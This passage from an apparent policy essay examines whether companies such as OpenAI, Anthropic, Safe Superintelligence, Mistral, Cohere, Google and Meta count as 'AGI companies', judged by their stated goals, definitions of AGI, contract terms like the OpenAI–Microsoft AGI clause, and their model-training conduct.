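The survey's practices have also been applied to a category that doesn't depend on a developer's goals. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 safety measures, citing the 2023 survey as a source for 15 of them. They focused on models that the AI Act treats as posing systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to areas such as public health, security or society as a whole. The Act places a model in this category when its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Depending on the type of risk, 70% to 86% of the experts agreed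 that pre-deployment risk assessments would be effective, and 62% to 87% agreed that third-party audits would be.

These figures are lower than the 98% in the earlier survey, but the new label may not be the reason. Uuk and colleagues asked whether a measure would reduce a particular risk, assuming the law required it and a competent regulator oversaw it, while the 2023 survey asked only whether labs should adopt it. The respondents also differed. About half of the earlier group worked at AGI labs, while 7.9% of the later group worked in industry. Both measures still ranked among the most popular, which fits the earlier authors' view that most of the practices in their survey did not depend on a lab's goal.

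### What the new label gained and lost

With the new label, Microsoft and Meta no longer needed special treatment. Uuk and colleagues included Meta because it had trained Llama 3.1 405B, which they thought was probably above the AI Act's threshold. The same approach covers Anthropic whether or not it uses the term "AGI", and a company cannot leave the category by changing what its website says.

Without a numerical threshold, however, the switch to "frontier AI" partly replaced one vague term with another. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed meaning and lists several competing definitions. Some compare a model with today's most advanced systems, others also test whether it is dangerous, and some critics dismiss the term as hype, as others had dismissed "AGI". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, sets no compute threshold,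 and accepts that the boundary will move. People who commented on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found it hard to distinguish frontier AI, foundation models and AGI.

The change also removed the early warning that a stated goal can provide. A start-up that has announced plans to build AGI but has not yet trained a large model does not count as a frontier developer. This matters little if the start-up needs years to catch up, but more if it can raise enough money to train a leading model within months. A company can also drop out of the category when its rivals overtake it, even though its models are no safer than before and its aim is the same. The forum post on terminology argued that models behind the frontier could still become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

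Finally, the word "frontier" describes how advanced a developer's models are but not what the developer is trying to build. The same post noted that the word has positive associations with discovery and innovation, and that the industry had adopted it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had named their joint industry body the Frontier Model Forum. A regulator who asks only about a company's current models has no particular reason to ask what it would do with an AGI, or how much risk it would accept to build one. Requiring companies to answer these questions is harder to justify under the "frontier" label, because a company can develop a frontier model without intending to build AGI.

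## OpenAI, which declared the goal and then said it may have been reached

OpenAI is the easiest company to classify by its stated goal, because it put the goal in writing before it had a product. Since then it has loosened its definition of AGI, signed and later rewrote a contract in which large sums depended on AGI, and released a model that its president believes may be AGI. Someone still has to decide which statement counts and what happens to the classification once the company says it has reached AGI.

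### The Charter and its definition

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It says that OpenAI will "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", though OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. The stated intention to build AGI meets the criterion on the literal reading. The mission alone does not commit OpenAI to building anything, since a charity or a government agency could adopt the same words.

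The definition requires a system to outperform people, not just match them, and "most economically valuable work" seems to include physical jobs such as nursing and construction. METR, by contrast, uses "AGI" for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level.

OpenAI also promised in the Charter that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Two respondents to the 2023 expert survey recommended that AGI labs in general make the same kind of promise.

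### Looser wording, and talk of superintelligence

In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition leaves out autonomy and work, and OpenAI did not explain how to measure it. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a web page from around April 2024, used the same definition and stated the aim in the present tense: "We are building safe and beneficial AGI".

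The older definition stayed in use alongside the new one. In September 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gave OpenAI's definition as systems generally smarter than humans. On the same day, *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quoted the one from the Charter. Fortune (2025) had reported a third version, in which AGI is a system that performs most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better. Fortune's paraphrase sets a lower bar than the Charter because it leaves out physical work and lets a system qualify by matching humans rather than outperforming them.

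These differences affect when OpenAI has reached the goal more than whether it counts as an AGI company, because a company that aims at any of the three has stated the goal. A system that is smarter than most people on tests of reasoning but unable to do most paid work could be AGI by OpenAI's 2023 wording but not by its Charter.

OpenAI was also looking beyond AGI by 2023. Its February essay called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and described the transition to a world with superintelligence as perhaps the most important project in human history. Nearly two years later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought "and it will matter much less" (Heath, *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*). In a January 2025 blog post, he expressed confidence that OpenAI had worked out how to create AGI in the traditional sense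 (Fortune, 2025). A press article from that month, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, adds that OpenAI was starting to turn to superintelligence.

By August, Altman's tone had changed. He told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" because rapid progress was making it harder to define, according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI* (2025). Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, found the same change of mood across the industry. But Altman still named AGI as a goal that October, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*. Asked for one sentence that would explain all of OpenAI's recent deals, he began, "we're trying to build very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence", as if the differences between the three did not matter much.

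OpenAI's most recent formal statement of its aims is *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), dated 26 April 2026. It repeats the mission, so the headline of heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) overstates the change. However, it uses the term "AGI" only twice, compared with 12 times in the shorter Charter, and it omits the Charter's commitment to build AGI directly. The closest replacement is a goal "to put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". This meets the stated-goal criterion on the equivalent-aim reading, because truly general AI has to exist before it can be distributed, but it is a weaker declaration than the Charter's.

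In 2023 OpenAI called for "great scrutiny of all efforts attempting to build AGI", which singles out organisations by their goal. In 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI deserved "an enormous amount of scrutiny given the weight of what we are doing", which is closer to judging an organisation by what it does.

### The contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. To pay for computing power, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The word "pre-AGI" mattered because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, as the software developer Simon Willison explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026).

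This gave the two companies opposite interests in how AGI was defined. An early declaration would free OpenAI from Microsoft's claims, while a later one would let Microsoft keep using technology in which it had invested more than $13 billion. According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so prematurely.

In December 2024 the technology publication The Information reported how the companies had dealt with this, in a passage that Willison reproduces. Under an undisclosed agreement from 2023, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, a total of about $100 billion. OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time, so the figure was the amount needed to pay the early investors in full, not an estimate of what a human-level machine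 would earn.

The profit threshold makes little sense as a test of intelligence. A brilliant system that cost too much to run at a profit would fail, while a limited but very popular assistant might pass. The threshold works better as a contract term, because it would have protected Microsoft from losing its rights before OpenAI's technology could repay it, and because profits are easier to estimate than general intelligence is to measure. Public reports do not explain how the threshold fitted with OpenAI's power to decide whether it had reached AGI. Perhaps it limited when OpenAI could make that declaration.

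The companies revised the terms twice more. The table compares what reaching AGI would have changed under each version.

| Version | Who would decide | What reaching AGI would change |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI, reportedly subject to the $100 billion test | Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI, and an independent expert panel would verify it | Microsoft would lose its exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to confidential research methods, but keep its rights to models and products through 2032 |
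| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing, because payments and licences run to fixed dates |

Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced, the expert panel would verify OpenAI's declaration of AGI, so it apparently had no role unless OpenAI made one. The announcement named no panel members and gave no definition for them to apply. The revised terms also made the panel's decision less important, since Microsoft would keep access even to models built after AGI, and its rights to research methods would end in 2030 even if the panel had not verified AGI by then.

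The same revision allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. Computing power can be measured, so the limits could apply immediately. The companies set them well above what developers then used to train leading models.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement so that it no longer relied on either. Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the payments at 20%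 of revenue, now up to an undisclosed cap. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

The two companies had excellent lawyers and a strong interest in settling the question, but after trying a profit threshold and then an expert panel, they ended up using calendar dates. This supports Schuett's doubt that any definition of general intelligence could work as a legal term, but does not prove the point, because the companies said they wanted predictability. Business partners can replace an uncertain event with a date when only money is at stake, but a government that worries about what an AGI might do cannot.

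Under the contract, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, which is why Microsoft needed protection against a premature claim. A law that imposed new duties on companies that reached AGI would create the opposite incentive, giving them reason to delay the declaration or to favour a definition they had not yet met.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had contractual force and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks from a report in The New Stack.

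News outlets disagreed about how much Brockman had claimed. Constantin's headline was that Brockman said AGI had arrived, and Franzen wrote that OpenAI considered Astra the likely onset of AGI. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported more carefully that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Fried's version best fits Brockman's quoted words, and it treats the claim as a senior executive's opinion, not a company announcement.

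Altman had been just as ambiguous. According to Windows Central, he suggested on a podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by". He also told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but a few days later called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". In the same exchange, reported in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he said AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs.

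The evidence published with Astra fits the 2023 definition better than the Charter's. Franzen reports a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well systems handle unfamiliar problems, though he warns that scores depend heavily on the software around the model. On a computer-use test, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model. This test is closer to paid work but covers only work done on a computer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that OpenAI left out one of its own benchmarks for economic work, the kind of evidence the Charter's definition calls for.

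Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it that way. This helps explain the objection that people who cite the goal are spreading the companies' hype. Because an amendment had ended the AGI clause four months earlier, Brockman could talk about AGI without affecting Microsoft's rights. But Astra was also a much stronger model than its predecessors, so the timing alone does not show that OpenAI had held back from making the claim because of the contract.

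OpenAI found that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, meaning that Astra could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing and restricted the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. The claim about AGI led to no comparable step. OpenAI had described in advance what "critical" meant and what it would do at that level, but it had no such definition or plan for AGI once the contract stopped referring to AGI.

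### Whether a company that has built AGI is still an AGI company

If only formal company statements count, nothing has changed yet, because OpenAI has not declared that it has built AGI. The question will return whenever OpenAI or another developer makes that declaration. It would not affect the conduct test, because Astra was OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 specialised processors, and OpenAI remains a frontier developer whatever it calls the result. The stated-goal criterion does need a decision, and three are plausible.

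On a strict reading, a company stops counting as an AGI company once it has built AGI. This reading suits research on the race to be first, such as a count of the projects still competing, and promises that stop making sense once somebody has succeeded. For example, OpenAI promised to assist a project that came close to AGI "before we do", which no project can do if OpenAI already has AGI.

For almost any other kind of oversight, this answer is perverse. It would release a company from its duties just when the system people had worried about came into use, and the company could trigger that release with an announcement. Its classification would also be unstable. If Altman's remark to Forbes had counted, OpenAI would have left the category and rejoined it within days.

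**The company still counts because it has built AGI.** The rule would then cover any organisation that aims to build AGI or says it has. This suits duties that concern existing systems, such as audits, incident reports, protection against theft and limits on release. A regulator would not have to decide whether Brockman was right, because OpenAI either has the kind of system the rule was meant to address or is still trying to build one.

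The rule's weakness is that a company can claim to have built AGI as easily as it can claim to be building it. Kimera, the company behind the assistant Nigel, would count as an AGI company alongside OpenAI unless the rule also set a minimum level of activity or size.

**The criterion changes to superintelligence.** A company would count if it aims to build AI far beyond human ability. This is useful for decisions about future AI that don't depend on whether AGI already exists, such as whether a company may start a particular training run, how much risk it may take and what plan it must have for controlling the result.

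OpenAI would probably qualify, but on weaker evidence than before. In an interview, Altman named superintelligence among the things OpenAI was trying to build. His October 2026 conversation with Cheeky Pint, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), shows how far superintelligence has replaced AGI in discussions of the company. In *Our principles*, however, he wrote about who should control superintelligence and did not commit OpenAI to building it. Nothing in it is as plain as the Charter's promise to attempt to build AGI directly.

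Replacing AGI with superintelligence in the criterion would also exclude every company that says it aims only for AGI, and the same problem would return once somebody announced that superintelligence had arrived. Adding superintelligence alongside AGI would be better. A rule for organisations that aim to build AGI or something more capable, or that say they have already done so, would cover OpenAI whichever of its statements one believes. However, the category would be an even poorer guide to how far a company has got, since it would treat a start-up with a plan and the developer of Astra alike. Duties that should become stricter as systems become more capable would need a separate trigger, like the cybersecurity threshold that delayed Astra's release.

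## Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence, Mistral and Cohere: other words for the goal, and denials of it

OpenAI is easy to classify because its Charter uses the term "AGI". Classifying four other companies depends much more on how one interprets their wording. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, avoids the term but expects something very similar to arrive. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist, is named after a more ambitious goal. Mistral, in Paris, and Cohere, in Toronto, train general-purpose language models, but their founders dismiss much of the talk about AGI.

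### What Anthropic says it is for

Lists of AGI companies usually include Anthropic, as the 2023 expert survey did, and some describe building AGI as its stated goal, though this is not in its mission statement. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic gives its mission as ensuring that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI. Like OpenAI's mission, this goal does not by itself commit the company to building anything.

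Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an earlier and much longer account of the company's purpose, doesn't use the term "AGI" either. It mixes goals with forecasts and reasons for taking part, and people who cite it as evidence of an aim need to distinguish between them.

Anthropic forecasts that AI systems may equal or exceed human performance at most intellectual tasks within a decade. This is close to a definition of AGI, but it is a prediction about the whole field and could come true without Anthropic. A footnote gives a likelihood of more than 10% that "we will develop broadly human-level AI systems within the next decade". "We" could mean Anthropic, but it more likely means humanity, because the estimate rests on industry-wide trends in spending and computing power.

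Anthropic gave its justification in a passage on why the company exists. It believed that some safety research has to use the most advanced models, which requires an organisation that can work with large models and puts safety first. It described its goals as, essentially, developing better techniques for making AI systems safer and better ways of identifying how safe they are. Someone who looked only for sentences containing the word "goal" would take Anthropic for a safety research institute.

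But the argument for working on advanced models implies a further aim. Anthropic wrote that many of its most serious safety concerns might arise only with near-human-level systems, and that progress on them would be difficult or impossible without access to such systems. In another footnote it added that some of this work requires developing AI systems internally rather than using someone else's. It follows that Anthropic expects to need near-human-level systems of its own. The company also listed capabilities research, which makes AI "generally better at any sort of task", as one of its three areas of research, partly because it supplies the models that the safety researchers study.

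On this account, human-level AI is a means to safety research. Anyone who chooses a means intends it, so it is fair to call human-level AI an aim of Anthropic's, though the company does not say so explicitly. The aim is also conditional. Anthropic wrote that if safety turned out to be unsolvable, nobody should develop very advanced AI, and its own role would be to sound the alarm.

Anthropic later described its position more bluntly. The forum user kouteiheika quotes a passage, written in the company's voice, saying that Anthropic thinks its work could be among the most far-reaching and dangerous inventions ever made. The passage calls the work a calculated bet, because if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. A forum comment is a poor source for a company's position, but Anthropic's published constitution makes the same argument in similar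 words and adds that "we are developing this very technology ourselves".

That is the closest thing to a declared aim in these documents. It is an admission of an activity and a justification for it, and the only goal it contains is to be at the frontier, wherever the frontier is.

### "Powerful AI" compared with AGI

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he disliked the term "AGI" because he found it imprecise and thought it had picked up too much hype and baggage from science fiction. He preferred "powerful AI", which e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision* judged to be quite similar to AGI. Amodei still used "powerful AI" in his January 2026 sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*. A short commentary on the sequel, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, lists five properties of powerful AI, which the table sets beside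 the usual definition of AGI. The details about fields and physical form come from the 2024 essay.

| Feature | AGI | Powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Level | At least human | Smarter than the best humans, such as Nobel Prize winners |
| Breadth | A wide range of cognitive tasks | Most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing |
| Autonomy | Not required | Works alone on long tasks |
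| Digital tools | Not required | Uses the tools a person would use when working remotely |
| Copies | Not required | Many copies can work together |
| Speed | Not required | Much faster than humans |
| Physical body | Not required | Not required, though it can operate machines through a computer |

Powerful AI is a stricter standard than AGI in almost every respect. A slow system that matched an ordinary adult across cognitive tasks, and only answered questions, would be AGI but would fall well short of what Amodei describes. A system that is powerful AI but not AGI is harder to imagine, though the definitions leave some room for one. Long-term memory storage counts towards Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score but is not among the five properties. *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology* also notes that Amodei does not mention robust generalisation, abstraction or models of the world.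 A brilliant system with a poor memory might therefore meet his description and still have an AGI score below 100%. It might also fail the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which seems to include physical work.

These differences are no larger than those between rival definitions of AGI. If Anthropic said it aimed to build powerful AI, it would clearly meet the stated-goal criterion on the equivalent-aim reading.

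Amodei tends to write about powerful AI as something that is coming, and says less about who is building it. "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", he wrote in the 2026 essay, without adding that Anthropic is one of the companies building it. The commentary suggests that developers could use the five properties as a checklist, "as Anthropic probably does". That is a reasonable guess, but the stated-goal criterion requires a statement from the company itself.

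Whether Anthropic meets the equivalent-aim reading therefore depends on whether one may combine several of its statements. It is better to include Anthropic, because all the premises are its own and the step from "we need these systems and must develop them ourselves" to "we aim to build them" is very short. A strict user of the criterion would leave it out because no single sentence names the system and states the intention to build it. The combined statements are weaker evidence than OpenAI's Charter provides, and anyone who writes that Anthropic has the stated goal of building AGI should show which statements they are relying on.

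Its conduct leaves no such doubt. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described its language models as among the most advanced in the world and reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for the company's products, including its own AI.

### Safe Superintelligence, with a clear goal and nothing to show

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. The company states its aim explicitly on its home page, *Superintelligence is within reach*: "SSI is our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap". It says it plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety stays ahead. Like Anthropic, SSI cites safety as its reason for existing, but it also names the system it wants to build.

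SSI nevertheless fails the literal reading of the criterion, because its home page mentions superintelligence but never AGI. This result is absurd for a company with no declared purpose other than superintelligence, and it is probably the best argument against reading the criterion so narrowly.

The equivalent-aim reading covers SSI, since superintelligence as usually defined is more than AGI. But Sutskever uses the word in an unusual way. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that people had coined "AGI" in reaction to "narrow AI" and that the term set too high a standard. Even a human being would not qualify, he said, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and have to keep learning. Patel suggested that by superintelligence he meant a mind that could learn to do every job, rather than one that already knew how, and Sutskever agreed. He compared it to a superintelligent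 15-year-old who knows very little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor.

A system like that might not count as AGI on release under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because the 15-year-old would not yet match a well-educated adult. It could qualify at once under a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The difference hardly affects SSI's classification, because SSI would be building a system meant to become able to do every job. It would matter for a duty that began when AGI existed, since the same system could first meet the definition months after release without anyone retraining it.

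In the same interview, Patel asked whether SSI still planned a "straight shot", or building superintelligence without selling weaker systems along the way. "Maybe," Sutskever replied. He saw merit in staying out of market competition, but said the company might change its plan because superintelligence could take a long time to build, or because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. His doubts were about what to release first, and he did not question the goal of building superintelligence.

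The interview appeared on 25 November 2025 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025), but FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) dates it to July 2026 and treats it as a recent softening. The date matters because SSI repeated its original wording after the interview. The joint press release announcing NVIDIA's investment in the company on 27 July 2026 again described SSI as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" (NVIDIA, 2026).

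There is little public evidence of what SSI has built. FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) found that by 14 November 2026, 29 months after its founding, the company had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration. An August launch rumoured by an investor had not happened, and FutureSearch gave SSI a 5% chance of showing anything before the end of the year.

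SSI has published no more research than many of the projects that the 2020 survey set aside as claims without activity, but its money and hardware set it apart. It has raised about $8 billion and employs roughly 50 people, according to FutureSearch. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion, and that it expected the new investment to multiply its computing power tenfold within 12 months. NVIDIA says it entered the partnership after obtaining "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. NVIDIA is not a neutral judge, because it hopes to sell more chips, but its account suggests that the research exists.

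A rule that exempted companies with few employees would risk exempting SSI, which is smaller than many ordinary software firms. Levy, its co-founder, suggested that this was intentional in a post quoted in Dina's article, where he wrote that deep learning happens when a small team operates a big computer. A minimum based on funding or computing power would exclude the invented company Alder but still cover SSI.

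The conduct test is inconclusive for SSI because outsiders do not know what it has trained. At the time of the interview, SSI had raised $3 billion. Sutskever argued that its computing power for research was closer to its rivals' than people might think, because they spend so much on serving customers and adding product features. Patel pointed to public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Outsiders cannot infer the size of any SSI model from either figure, and a tenfold increase in computing power could soon make the comparison obsolete.

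FutureSearch also forecasts that SSI will reach a model comparable with the frontier around April 2031 without showing the public anything before then, so outsiders would learn of it through leaks and expert assessment. A date that far ahead is little more than a guess, but the scenario is possible, and it is the strongest case for paying attention to stated goals. Anyone who relied on published models would miss SSI for years, even though they could have put it on a list of AGI companies in June 2024 by reading its website.

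### Mistral and Cohere, which build the models and dismiss the talk

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, gave the best-known rejection of AGI by the head of a company that trains large language models. He told The New York Times in April 2024 that the whole AGI rhetoric was about creating God, and that as a strong atheist he did not believe in AGI. Mistral advertises "frontier AI" rather than AGI.

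Cohere's founders have made narrower claims. Aidan Gomez, its chief executive and a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, told The Guardian in October 2023 that long-term dangers such as human extinction deserved study, but that talking about them could distract politicians from more immediate harms. His co-founder Nick Frosst told The New York Times in May 2025 that the technology that developers were building at the time was not enough to reach AGI.

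Only Mensch rejected AGI itself. Gomez was talking about which risks politicians should deal with first, and Frosst made a technical forecast. None of them promised that his company would not build a system with human-level abilities. A developer could agree with all three and still make its general-purpose models more capable every year.

The equivalent-aim reading requires a positive aim, though, and Mistral and Cohere both describe theirs without naming a level of ability. Cohere's job advertisements have given its mission as "to scale intelligence to serve humanity". Counting that as equivalent to aiming for AGI would bring in nearly every company in the industry, because any continued improvement of AI leads to AGI if taken far enough. Neither company qualifies on these statements, but they date from 2023 to 2025, and a company can adopt the goal later, as Amazon and Alibaba did.

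Mistral and Cohere do train large general models. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns, and uses about 41 billion of them at a time. Command A, which Cohere released in March 2025, has 111 billion, and Cohere advertised that it could run on two specialised processors. Despite their view of AGI, both companies also joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

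### How the four companies compare

| Company | Literal reading | Equivalent-aim reading | Conduct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Yes, if one combines several statements | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Mistral (statements to 2024) | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere (statements to 2025) | No | No | Yes, unless the size threshold is high |

The literal reading leaves out all four companies and hides their differences, which a campaigner would miss by searching company websites for "AGI". Amodei avoids the word because he finds it vague, SSI is aiming for something beyond AGI, and Mensch rejects the idea.

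On the equivalent-aim reading, the table classifies Anthropic and Mistral differently, and this is the hardest difference in the table to justify. Both want to be at the frontier of AI, and if the frontier reaches human-level ability, a company that keeps up will have built AGI, whatever it calls the result. Mistral could reasonably ask why the same ambition counts as an aim to build AGI for one company and not the other.

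Anthropic predicted that AI might reach human level within a decade and explained why it would need such systems. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that he does not believe in AGI, so nobody can infer from the company's ambition that he intends to build it. This difference in stated aims is real, but it means that Anthropic is on the list of AGI companies partly because it published a long and candid account of its reasoning, while Mistral is off it because Mensch is a sceptic. If he is wrong about where the technology leads, his scepticism will not make Mistral's models any less capable or dangerous.

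SSI has a declared goal but no visible model, while Cohere has published models but no declared goal. A rule that required both a stated aim and large-scale training would certainly cover Anthropic, would cover SSI only if someone could inspect its work, and would not cover Mistral or Cohere. A rule that required either one would cover all four, though perhaps not Cohere if the training threshold was high.

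The wider rule suits these companies better, provided that each company's duties depend on which part of the rule it meets. SSI can already publish a plan for controlling a superintelligence, including what would make the company stop, even though outsiders have no model to test. Mistral and Cohere can commission audits of the models they release. If asked for an AGI plan, Mensch would probably reply that there is no such thing as AGI, but he can say what Mistral would do if a model showed a particular dangerous capability, whatever he thinks of the term.

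## Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX: goals held by one unit or adopted late

Safe Superintelligence has only one aim, so its goal is easy to attribute. Large technology companies are harder to classify. The goal of building AGI may belong to one research unit in a business that mostly sells advertising, software or rocket launches. A company may also adopt the goal long after its founding, and later reword it or stop mentioning it.

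Aguirre's *Who's Involved?* names eight companies that have "explicitly stated they intend to develop AGI". It lists only Google's research unit, Google DeepMind, but the whole of Meta. Elon Musk's xAI is listed as an independent company because the list dates from before SpaceX bought it. Microsoft and Amazon are missing, although Amazon already had a team named after AGI. Each choice is defensible, but they don't all follow from a single rule.

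### Google: an AGI unit inside a company that promises helpful AI

DeepMind was founded in 2010 to build AGI, and Google bought it in 2014. Aguirre quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that "part of the agreement" was that DeepMind would keep pursuing general AI. On this account, Google accepted the goal as a condition of the purchase. But this was a term in a private agreement rather than a public declaration, and it may have required Google only to let DeepMind continue.

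Google's parent company, Alphabet, calls itself a collection of businesses in *ITEM 1. BUSINESS*, the opening part of its annual report for 2025, and says it has been "AI-first" since 2016. In a letter looking ahead to 2026, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the company was advancing its models "to make AI helpful for everyone". That phrase specifies no level of ability, so it fails the equivalent-aim reading for the same reason as Cohere's mission "to scale intelligence". Alphabet's report presumably had no AGI-related language, since The Motley Fool found such language only in Meta's.

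By these documents alone, Alphabet would not count as an AGI company, even though it owns one of the best-known AGI developers. But its accounts show that AI research is a major expense for the group, not just for one subsidiary. For the last quarter of 2025, Alphabet reported an operating loss of $5.9 billion on "Alphabet-level activities", up from $2.8 billion a year earlier, and attributed these costs mainly to shared AI research and development. The figure does not separate AGI research from other work.

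Control over AI is also shared between DeepMind and its parents. Google (2026) reports that a DeepMind forum approves releases of its models, and that an "AGI Futures Council" brings together Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. Since board members sit on the council, Alphabet's directors probably know what DeepMind is trying to do. The council is not evidence of a stated aim to build AGI, because a company could set one up to prepare for an AGI that somebody else builds.

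Alphabet fairly counts as an AGI company because of DeepMind's stated goal rather than its own. DeepMind qualifies from 2010. Google qualifies from 2014 if buying DeepMind meant adopting its goal, but probably from 2023 if Google must have stated the goal itself. DailyAI's *Zuckerberg says Meta is joining the race to build AGI* (2024) gives 2023 as the year Google stated its AGI ambitions. Alphabet would leave the category only if it sold DeepMind or DeepMind gave up the goal.

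### Meta: a goal that the chief executive announced

Meta trained large models for years without claiming to pursue AGI. Fortune (2024) wrote that the race for AGI "was historically never the company's main concern". Jerome Pesenti, Meta's vice president of AI until mid-2022, called AGI "technobabble", according to DailyAI. The 2023 expert survey therefore had to include Meta based on its conduct.

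That changed in January 2024, when Mark Zuckerberg announced in an Instagram video that Meta was "building full general intelligence" and would bring two of its AI research teams closer together to do it. VentureBeat also quotes his caption as saying "Our long-term vision is to build general intelligence". He left out the word "artificial", but that matters only when searching for the exact term. Zuckerberg said that Meta's next generation of services required general intelligence, so it was a means to better products, much as Anthropic treats human-level AI as a means to safety research. But he stated outright that Meta would build it.

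In June 2025 Meta renamed its AI operation Meta Superintelligence Labs, and a month later Zuckerberg wrote of building "personal superintelligence", a system that helps each user pursue their own goals. Under a strict version of the literal reading, Meta stopped being an AGI company that summer because it replaced "AGI" with "superintelligence", a more ambitious term. Treating a stated aim as current until the company retracts it avoids this result.

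In the 2024 announcement, Zuckerberg also promised to make Meta's general intelligence open source, so that others could use and modify it. But in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. A company can keep its goal while changing the conditions attached to it, and those conditions may matter more to a regulator than whether the company calls the goal "general intelligence" or "superintelligence".

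Meta still held the goal in 2026, judging by the AGI-related language in its annual report. Late that year its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that superintelligence was coming soon and urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI. Giella quotes him as finding it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people in every field. His warning concerns a far more extreme system than a personal assistant, and it does not mean that Meta has dropped its goal.

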